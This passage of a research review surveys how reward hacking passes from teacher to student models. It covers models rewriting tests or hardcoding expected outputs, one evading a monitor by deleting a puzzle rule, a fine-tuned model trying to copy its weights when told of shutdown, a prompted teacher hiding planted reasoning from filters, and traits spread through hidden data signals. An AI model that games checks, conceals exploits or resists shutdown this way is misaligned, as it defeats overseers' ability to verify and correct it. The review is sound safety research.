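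For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of cheats among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before any training to 41% after both stages. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 3% to 38%, and for Qwen3-8B it reached 17%. On the harder LeetCode problems, the rates after both stages were 10% to 14%. In one example, the visible tests covered two lists of numbers, and Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned 6 for the first list, 14 for the second and 0 for anything else.

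Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit the reward, because memorising a test's answers is a different method from rewriting the test. That may be right, but much of the effect comes from the second stage of training, since Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3% of these solutions after imitation alone. The prompt also had the same form as in Countdown, including the statement of what would earn a reward, so these problems were more familiar to the models than the benchmark names suggest.

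### Ways of preventing it

The researchers tried several ways to stop Qwen2.5-7B from cheating. Two added an instruction not to tamper with the test, one mild and one strict. Another subtracted a penalty from the reward for each cheat. Another, inoculation prompting, told the model during training to use the loophole, then removed that instruction afterward. All of these methods brought cheating below 20%, as did deleting the cheats before imitation, but they had different effects on honest work.

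| Method | What the developer has to know | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction | Where the loophole is | Settled near 40% |
| Strict instruction | Where the loophole is | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Where the loophole is | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for cheating | Which attempts cheat, throughout reinforcement learning | Recovered and kept improving |
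| Deleting cheats before imitation | Which traces cheat, once | About 78%, the highest |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B used the loophole almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. Raising the penalty also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

Khalifa and colleagues recommend deleting the cheats from a dataset wherever a developer can check it once. This is easy in Countdown because a computer can verify the arithmetic exactly. Penalizing cheats there requires only comparing the files before and after, since every cheat in this game involves editing something that shouldn't be edited. Few real tasks allow either exact verification or a file comparison that reveals every cheat.

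Ward and colleagues ran the same game with a monitor that could detect only one kind of cheat, rewriting a test so that it passed trivially. When they penalised whatever the monitor flagged, the model stopped using that cheat entirely. It learned instead to delete the rule about using each number once, which it did in about 26% of attempts without being flagged.

### Honest answers can still teach cheating

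Training on a dataset with no cheats in it can apparently cause cheating too. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong case.

The researchers generated the data with a prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this instruction, the model special-cased 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem, preferred honest ones and threw out any remaining cheats. They used a language model as judge, but also read many of the solutions themselves and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest programs.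 They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on its own solutions, as though the instruction had never been there.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than it had before training, and nearly as much as a model trained only on cheats with the instruction left in. One commenter reasonably objected to that comparison because a model trained with the instruction can learn to cheat only when told to. The more useful control, a model trained on honest solutions with the instruction left in, cheated less than before, as expected.

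The difference probably lies in the reasoning. In the honest dataset, 50% of the traces mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. In one trace, GPT-4o-mini has to find the smallest of three numbers and notices that a test expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considers adding a condition to get round the faulty test, decides to implement the correct logic first, and writes an honest program. In another, it decides to return the wrong number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then writes correct code. An outcome filter keeps both traces, so a student that imitates them practises thinking about how to satisfy a faulty test.

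Another commenter suggested why this could outweigh 146 honest answers. GPT-4o-mini already tended to answer honestly, so it learned little from the answers, but it did not usually reason about beating tests, so it learned a lot from the reasoning. Reasoning that way more often then led it to cheat more often. Results from other models fit this explanation. The same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training and so had more to learn from honest answers. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it.

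That pattern across different models also makes it unlikely that the whole effect comes from a hidden signature that only a copy of the teacher could pick up. Training on the programs without the reasoning would have been a more direct test. Commenters proposed this, and the experimenters agreed it would be valuable but had not run it.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* supports the idea with the opposite case. Models generated solutions under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then were trained on those solutions under a prompt that permits it. This kept them from learning to special-case tests or flatter users, even though the training signal was still faulty.

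In the experiment by ariana_azarbal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini misbehaved because a prompt told it to. The experiment therefore shows that a student can pick up a tendency from reasoning even when the answers are filtered, but not that an outcome-trained teacher would produce such reasoning. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat. Still, outcome-trained models do produce related reasoning without special prompting. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward.

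The clean run in Countdown-Code suggests otherwise. Its honest traces did come from an outcome-trained teacher, o4-mini, and a student that imitated them hardly cheated even after reinforcement learning. If talk of beating tests was common in those traces, it did no visible damage. Such talk may have been rare, since o4-mini usually solved the puzzle and had little need to reason about the test. Some of it may also never have reached the student, because OpenAI supplies only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning. The Countdown result deserves more weight on the question of outcome-trained teachers, but it comes from one student on one task.

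### Cheating as the whole lesson

In both experiments, open cheating was rare or absent from the data. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used data consisting entirely of open cheating. GPT-4o wrote 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of harmless task. In each dialogue, the user asks for something and explains how they will score it, and the assistant gives a poor response that scores well. For example, the user might score an email by its polite phrases, or a summary by how short its sentences are. A GPT-4o judge removed anything harmful or dishonest.

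The researchers trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on these dialogues, with no reinforcement learning. The students exploited scoring methods they had never seen and preferred graders who knew less. When asked to write reward functions, they wrote ones that returned the maximum score. When playing chess through a computer's command line, the trained model tried to hack the game 94% of the time. But when a prompt told it to hack, it succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 27% before training, perhaps because every training example was a single exchange.

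GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scoring. It described plans for a dictatorship and, when told it would be shut down, tried to copy its weights elsewhere. It generally gave misaligned responses less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy its weights. Training on the coding dialogues alone did not produce this broader misalignment, which is somewhat reassuring about students that learn only programming tricks. But the cheating and the misalignment persisted when the researchers mixed many ordinary dialogues into the training data.

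GPT-4o was following instructions here, so these results don't measure how often an outcome-trained teacher would produce such material. They do show that a student can apply cheating to new tasks without any rewards if its demonstrations contain enough cheating of enough different kinds. The students trained on o4-mini's demonstrations saw only one trick, in about 1% of their data, and needed rewards before they cheated much.

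### Filtering by answer and by reasoning

Developers mostly filter demonstrations by their answers, because this takes little effort. DeepSeek's filters for R1's students checked whether the answer was right and whether the text was readable. An answer filter can fail when a cheat passes the same check as an honest solution, as in Countdown. A stricter check fixed that without anyone having to read the reasoning. A similar problem arises in science questions, where a model can guess an answer and then verify it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a check on the final answer cannot distinguish this from a proper derivation.

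It is hard to say how strict the check must be, but removing a small part of the cheats isn't enough. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of leading models working through long coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and the cheats they labelled came from models prompted to cheat. The student cheated on fewer than about 5% of 99 new tasks when its training records had passed through a perfect filter, and on more than that when the filter had caught only a fifth of the cheats. When a prompt told it to cheat, the student trained on perfectly filtered records did so on about 30% of tasks, the same as Qwen3-32B before this training. They ran each method only once.

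A stricter answer check would not have removed GPT-4o-mini's honest programs, because nothing was wrong with them. Only a filter that checks the reasoning could have removed the traces that contained plans to satisfy a faulty test. Such a filter is a form of process supervision, applied to the teacher's text before the student learns from it, and it works only if the reasoning shows what the teacher was doing.

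A model's written reasoning often does not show that it exploited the reward. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, in which the model writes down the exploit, from implicit reward hacking, in which it uses a shortcut and writes plausible reasoning that conceals it. Outcome training can produce implicit hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that came with a hint. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when it was removed or replaced, but its traces read like ordinary attempts at the problem. A hack can also be visible in a program but not in the reasoning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents submitted code that contained a hack, while their reasoning omitted it or presented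 it as legitimate. A developer therefore needs to filter both the reasoning and the answers, but an implicit hack can pass both filters if the answer check is weak.

The most direct test of reasoning filters used a teacher model instructed to get past them. *Generalisation Hacking*, by Geodesic Research, studies deliberative alignment, in which a model answers questions with a set of written principles in its prompt. The developer filters the answers and reasoning, then trains the model on what remains, with the principles removed. Geodesic explained this process to a large Qwen3 model and told it to follow the principles, which forbade exploiting leaked information, while planting reasoning that would make the trained model flatter users in a different setting. It also told the model never to mention these instructions.

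The model wrote 4,850 responses to multiple-choice questions. An answer filter removed 476 of them for reward hacking, which left 4,374. Geodesic then compared four filters on the reasoning:

| Filter on the reasoning | Traces removed | Share of the 4,374 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that checks only for use of the principles | 130 | 3% |
| Judge that also looks for signs of reward hacking | 984 | 22% |
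| Keyword filter, then the same judge | 2,041 | 47% |
| Keyword filter, then a judge that looks for suspicious goals | 2,209 | 51% |

For each run, Geodesic trained the model on 1,000 of the surviving responses. Training on the planted reasoning made the model exploit leaked information less often, so a developer testing for this would have called the training a success. But exploitation was still about one and a half times as common as after honest training. Honest training also made the model less inclined to flatter users. After training on the planted reasoning, flattery stayed at its original level or rose, and this effect persisted even with the strictest filter. Reward hacking stayed low on a third kind of task, which the teacher had not been instructed to influence.

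This teacher also misbehaved only because a prompt told it to, and it did so far more deliberately than anyone has observed in an outcome-trained teacher. The filters could also have been stronger. Many surviving traces would look suspicious to a person who knew about the flattery, but the judges did not know what to look for, and a real developer wouldn't either. Filtering on the reasoning removed half of the data, but what remained was still enough to change the student. Because the teacher and the student were the same model, a commenter suspected that part of the effect had not come from the readable reasoning.

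## Traits carried by data that do not show them

Process supervision and filters on reasoning traces both rely on a person or model being able to spot problems by reading the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait. If this happens in ordinary distillation, a reviewer could approve every step of every trace and the student could still pick up an unwanted trait.

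### Numbers, code and reasoning

Cloud and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1 model a trait, such as a love of owls, either by stating it in the prompt or by fine-tuning. They had this teacher model continue lists of numbers, and a strict filter removed any reply that was not a plain list such as "285, 574, 384". They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without any prompt about owls, and asked the resulting student model questions such as what its favourite animal was.

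Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. These figures come from *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the version of the study that *Nature* published in April 2026.

Harmful traits passed through numbers too. In these tests the teacher was a misaligned model, and the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, as Scientific American reported. The students still gave unethical and dangerous answers more often.

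The test closest to real distillation used worked solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from a teacher that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and the researchers kept only those with a correct answer and reasoning that looked aligned. This filter was stricter than the one DeepSeek applied to the traces for R1's students. The student trained on the filtered solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

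Poor filtering could explain all this if the data contained clues to the trait that the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues looked for such clues by asking language models to classify the data, by placing many examples in a model's prompt to see whether the model picked up the trait, and by reading examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The trait also did not transfer to students built on a different model, which suggests that the data contained no meaningful clue to it. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Traits did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore states the condition for transfer as a teacher and student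 with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

### Why unrelated data can be enough

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start from identical weights, and the teacher then changes slightly. If the student takes one small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any data, its weights move towards the teacher's.

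A simplified version shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

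$$\Delta^\top \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The choice of data affects $J$, and so the size of the overlap, but the overlap cannot be negative because it is a squared length. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher, its $J$ is different and the overlap can have either sign, which is why the theorem requires a shared starting point.

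The weights that make a model prefer owls also slightly affect which numbers it writes. A student model that starts from the same weights can learn to match those numbers by changing the weights that affect both, and so acquire the preference for owls too. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A student learned to recognise digits from a teacher although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

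The earlier formula for a perfect student covers only the kind of text that the student copies. The theorem extends to behaviour on other tasks, but it gives only the direction of one small step, not how far the student will go or whether the trait will be strong enough to notice. A model that has been through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning is also no longer a slight variation on its base.

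### What the follow-up studies varied

Most of the follow-up studies trained their students with LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for training by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on to them. The rank of the add-on determines how complicated a change it can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank and also tried full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. In one series, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

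Nief and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. A student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT chose the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of the training settings.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw no effect under full fine-tuning in three models. In their account, the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to a model's internal activations, and the student learns to add a similar one. This would explain why some traits don't transfer. They tested 16 animals on Qwen. Steering could not make four of them the model's favourite, and students did not pick up a preference for any of these.

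The effect does not depend on LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it with full fine-tuning, and with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought inadequate. The model Tang's group used had 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Nief's group therefore seem right that the effect is sensitive to settings, but wrong to call it an artefact of LoRA. A developer can't assume that training all the weights will prevent it.

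Traits can also pass through data other than lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes eight new fine-tuning tasks, all of which transmitted animal preferences.

Traits do not seem to pass through faint meanings in the data that a better reviewer could find. An example of such a meaning would be a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If learned associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests that the trait is carried by arbitrary structure the teacher and student share.

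This was a single kind of test on two fairly small models, and Hadley and Gultepe don't treat it as proof. They also examined the original model's activations while it read the data and found no sign of the animal. They did find some sign in the gradients, which show how training on the data would change the model, but only when the teacher had been given its trait by a steering vector rather than a prompt. Even in the steering-vector case, the researchers knew which animals to look for, and a developer checking for an unknown trait would not.

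Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, varied the amount of data. With few examples, a student often acquired a vague version of the trait. For example, a tiger-loving teacher might produce a lion-loving student. After subtracting the changes in a control student, the teacher's animal rose more than any other candidate for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 of 16 with 40,000. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

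The pattern also held for a more worrying trait, in students trained only on numbers from a teacher told to be evil. Language-model judges rated 10.7% of the students' answers unsafe after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who tries out a small sample of traces before a large run could therefore see little wrong. Whether the same growth occurs in a large, varied collection of useful reasoning is unknown, because these datasets contained nothing else for the student to learn.

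### Back into the same base, or into another

Developers distil outcome-trained models into students that either share the teacher's base model or do not, and the theorem depends on this difference. Some train the teacher's own base on its outputs, as with DeepSeek's R1 and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0. Merging several specialised copies of one model into a single student also preserves the shared base.

In all these cases the condition holds, so the student could pick up any change that reinforcement learning made in the teacher, including changes that are useless for the tasks in the traces. Reading the traces more carefully would not prevent this.

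Traits can also pass from teacher to student in on-policy distillation, where the student itself writes the training text that a reviewer would read. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful responses, then trained students from the same starting model on harmless prompts. Students became misaligned both when they imitated the teacher's responses and when they wrote their own for the teacher to score, and the effect was stronger in the second case.

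DeepSeek's six small students did not share a base model with their teacher, since their bases came from other companies. Tang and colleagues measured how much a shared base matters, using models whose training history they knew. They trained students on numbers generated by animal-loving teachers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical (median) rise among those, in percentage points |
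|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore transfer between models that don't share a base, but the effect was usually very small. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models than within the same model. Khalifa and colleagues' clean run is consistent with this, since their Qwen student hardly cheated after imitating o4-mini's honest traces. The run doesn't show that a student built on o4-mini's own base would have stayed as honest.

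Using an unrelated base model is an imperfect safeguard, because traits sometimes transfer anyway. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed every mention of the name from its outputs and trained a Gemma student on them. After 100,000 examples, the student favoured GPT over any other identity. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing a positive view of subjects such as New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking prose. Prose can carry faint but meaningful hints more easily than numbers can, so this transfer may partly be a failure to filter them out.

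The larger exception is on-policy distillation. When Tang and colleagues used it, students with a different base model from the teacher's acquired the teacher's preference for an animal in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. The training text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities favoured its name, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the calculation. Someone could therefore have noticed much of the signal by inspecting the probabilities, but not by reading the text.

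### Traits that came from rewards

Nearly all of these teachers got their traits from a prompt or from fine-tuning on examples. A habit learned from outcome rewards may be harder to pass on, because it can depend on circumstances and involve some skill. It might also be spread differently through the weights. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests more complicated traits, including one obtained by optimising a reward.

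In the main test, a Qwen model plays chess against a strong program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. The researchers searched for a steering vector that maximised a reward for winning and for serious hacking. The steered teacher won 90.6% of its games. The researchers then had it continue 100,000 lists of numbers and trained three students from the same base model on those lists.

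The students' training data contained no chess or cheating, yet they tried to hack in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered with random vectors, tried to hack in at most 7.3% of games. Each student played 64 games, so the rates are rough, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

This comes closer to the case that matters for outcome-trained teachers, but differs from it in two ways. The reward included hacking as a goal in itself, while in ordinary outcome training hacking is a by-product. The optimisation also changed only a single vector added to the model, whereas reinforcement learning changes weights throughout the model, and students seem to copy single-vector changes most easily.

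In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues did change the teacher's weights. They fine-tuned the teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when they trained only the attention layers of both models. A control student stayed at 26.6%. The skill did not transfer when the student came from another model family.

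Hidden transfer can also include the conditions that trigger a behaviour. One teacher answered in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the others. A tendency to cheat only when the checker is weak is also conditional, and tests with good checkers would miss it.

These transfers often required more information than text provides, or much more text. In the chess test, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text. The French habit also transferred through text alone, but from a dataset 50 times as large. In a fourth experiment, a student trained on text alone to predict the outputs of a small random network learned the format of the answers but could not predict them. DeepSeek's students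 had only text, so their exposure was probably weaker than the chess result suggests.

There is only indirect evidence that a teacher trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes passes on traits in this way. Askin and colleagues cite a study of reward hacking in a company's own training environments, where filtering out the episodes with hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. They count this as subliminal learning, but the transfer could also have been visible if the remaining episodes contained reasoning about how to satisfy a test. Telling the two apart would require a teacher that had learned an exploit from rewards, a student trained on that teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and a control teacher trained in the same way with the loophole closed.

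A teacher model can also pass on a trait through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models with GRPO to write lists of invented words or numbers. The reward for each list was the probability assigned to it by a judge, which was a copy of the student's base model with a favourite animal. The student saw none of the judge's text. Clear transfer occurred in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals.

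The shifts were tiny. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7% and seldom affected which animal the student named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. But they found that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could influence the student's answers, so a score can convey more than the intended judgement.

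## Process rewards that are themselves built from outcomes

A student trained on step scores is closer to what Karnofsky and the MONA researchers had in mind than an imitator is, because it writes its own steps and someone or something judges each one. The protection this gives depends on what produces the scores. Few developers would pay people to label steps on the scale that Lightman and colleagues did. The cheaper sources are automatic checks of where a step leads, judge models, and the token probabilities of a teacher model, all of which can bring outcomes back into the student's training.

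### Labels from where a step leads

Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they have a language model continue the solution from that point eight times and compare each final answer with the known one. If $a_1,\dots,a_8$ are the answers and $a^*$ is the correct one, the soft label is the share that match:

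$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if any of the eight answers matches and 0 if none does.

The face-mask problem, in which a model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", shows how these labels can differ from a person's. With invented counts, the labels for that step and some alternatives might be:

| Step | Correct continuations | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
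|---|---|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| There are 2 days in a day | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Incorrect |
| He uses 3 masks a day | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | Incorrect |
| A sound start on a long algebraic method | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Correct |

The nonsensical step scores well because it supplies the 2 that the next step needs, while the algebra scores zero because the continuing model can't finish it. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on hard labels for convenience. If the continuing model recovers from a mistake one time in ten, that mistake has a 57% chance of getting a hard label of 1 from eight attempts.

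In school mathematics these errors do little harm. Reinforcement learning on the resulting step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward model was trained on final answers.

Unlike most bad steps in mathematics, cheating leads to good results when the check is weak. Suppose a developer labelled steps this way in the coding version of Countdown, where a model can pass by rewriting the test. All eight continuations from a rewritten test would pass, so the rewriting step would get a label of 1, while an honest start on a puzzle too hard for the model would get 0. An ordinary outcome reward spreads credit over the whole solution, but these labels would single out the cheating step, so training might reinforce it faster.

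A developer can also get step labels without running continuations. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier only on whether final answers are right, then applies it to unfinished solutions. The verifier is trained to minimise squared error, so its best possible score for an unfinished solution is the probability that the solution will end correctly. *AutoPSV* labels a step as a mistake when this score falls sharply.

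Some simple algebra shows how much of the outcome survives in such scores. Let $V_t$ be the estimated chance of success after step $t$, and score each step by how much it changes that chance. For a solution of $T$ steps with final reward $R$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0 = R - V_0$$

If the chance of success starts at 0.5, then moves to 0.8, 0.3 and finally 1, the steps score +0.3, −0.5 and +0.7. They add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting chance, $V_0$. Since $V_0$ is the same for every solution to a problem, ranking solutions by their total step score gives the same order as ranking them by result.

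Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected reward has the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, whatever policy writes the continuations. They also show that using the expected reward itself as the step score, as *Math-Shepherd* does in its soft labels, can favour a worse policy.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude several automatic labelling methods, including this one, from the approval that MONA uses, because the labels depend on observing what an action leads to.

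### A frozen model in place of the future

Training myopically and having an unchanging model write the continuations may not be enough, even though the student could then gain nothing from setting things up for its own later steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this setup in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary of an application to a frozen model, which accepted or rejected the application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval score for the summary.

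MONA had prevented reward hacking in this task when a language model rated the summary, but the hacking returned when the frozen model supplied the approval. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions varied with that tone. Changing only the nationality in an application changed how well the agent did, so nationality was influencing the decisions.

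In the summaries from ordinary reinforcement learning, tone can carry this information. One applicant earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. When the applicant was a Welsh woman, who should be accepted according to the biased data, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the applicant was an English woman with the same finances, who should be rejected, the summary emphasized how little disposable income she had left.

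Myopic training removed any reason for the agent to coordinate with its future self, but the agent could still gain by influencing the frozen model. In the causal diagram behind MONA, approval has no arrow from later events. This experiment added one, because the summary affected the frozen model's decision, the decision affected the reward, and the reward became the approval. The frozen model did not need to learn a code, since a gloomy description of someone's finances already makes rejection more likely.

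A myopic student trained on these step scores learns to take whichever step gives the frozen model the best chance of a high reward. In reinforcement learning, this is one round of policy improvement, the basic operation by which outcome training improves a policy. A developer who replaced the frozen model with the improved student and repeated the process would be doing ordinary outcome training in separate rounds.

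Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe, according to how much they depend on outcomes:

| How the overseer decides on approval | What can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that would help the overseer finish it |
| Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps whose usefulness the overseer can see |
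| Asks a more powerful predictor | Also hacks that the predictor foresees but does not report |
| Finishes the task in an accurate simulator | Also hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish it in a simulator | Most hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning would reward |
| Watches the real episode and scores the result | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would reward |

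The loan experiment is an example of the fourth method, with a frozen model replacing the overseer. *Math-Shepherd* also uses a model to finish the task, and its simulation can include everything relevant because a mathematics problem is entirely text.

### Judges that learned from results

A judge model that scores a step by reading it, without running anything, satisfies the rule against observing consequences. But it may have learned from results what good steps look like, in which case its approval resembles that of the powerful predictor in the ranking. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of such a predictor, in which an overseer of the loan task sets up a prediction market on how much reward each summary will earn. Traders notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward, and have no reason to mention that the designers would object. The overseer then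 approves the summary.

An outcome-trained judge could approve an exploit in the same way, without intending to deceive. If the checker used in its training accepted rewritten tests, then by the reasoning in *AutoPSV* an accurate score for a step that rewrites the test is close to 1. Making the judge a better predictor wouldn't help, because it would then reliably reward the exploit, whereas a poor predictor might fail to predict that the exploit works and give it a low score.

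This argument applies most directly to a judge that estimates the chance of success. A developer can instead ask a language model whether a step is honest, and the model may still be able to tell after outcome training. But the question the judge is asked doesn't fully determine its score. In Kim and Choi's experiments, a judge's preference for an animal influenced students through scores unrelated to animals.

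Recent evidence on the reliability of such judges mostly concerns one kind of score, the probability that a teacher model assigns to a student's text. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions from small students and counted how often the larger teacher's scores favoured a wrong answer over a right answer to the same question. With Qwen3 teachers, this happened for 35% to 39% of mathematics questions. On a hard general-knowledge test, the figure was 59.7% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 65.6% with the 32-billion-parameter one. These scores add up over all the tokens in a solution, so its length may account for some of the errors.

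*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with teachers of different strengths. A 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO gave much worse guidance than its 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart. A teacher helped if its scores separated the student's correct attempts from the incorrect ones, but the teacher's own ability predicted this poorly.

The concern for the safety case is a judge that correctly identifies what will succeed and therefore approves cheating, whereas judges that favour wrong answers are a problem for the developer. There is little direct evidence of judges approving cheating for this reason, because these studies measured whether scores matched the right answers, on tasks without a planted exploit. The reasons to expect it come from the mathematics of outcome-trained scores and the experiment with the frozen model.

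### The teacher's probabilities as the reward

On-policy distillation scores a student's output in far more detail than any of these methods. Each token the student generates gets a score of $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_S$, where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to that token. The score is positive when the teacher's probability is higher.

*On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the method to a chess program that labels each of a player's moves, from "blunder" to "brilliant". The method also takes little compute. The paper cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 hours of processor time using distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

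The chess comparison also shows why detailed scores need not mean independence from results. A chess program calls a move a blunder because it damages the player's prospects of winning. The same holds for a teacher that reinforcement learning has brought to the best policy under a KL penalty. As derived earlier, the probability that such a teacher gives to a text $y$ satisfies

$$\log \pi_T(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \frac{R(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

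where $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, $R$ is the outcome reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Substituting this into the student's average score over whole solutions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\big[\log \pi_T(y) - \log \pi_S(y)\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}[R(y)]}{\beta} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_0) - \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on the student, so maximising the teacher's scores is the same as maximising the outcome reward with the teacher's KL penalty. The student's best policy is therefore the same as under outcome training, even though no checker looks at the student's work. In the earlier example of an exploit that passes an otherwise impossible test, with $\beta$ at 0.2, the student should use the exploit in about 60% of attempts, as the teacher does.

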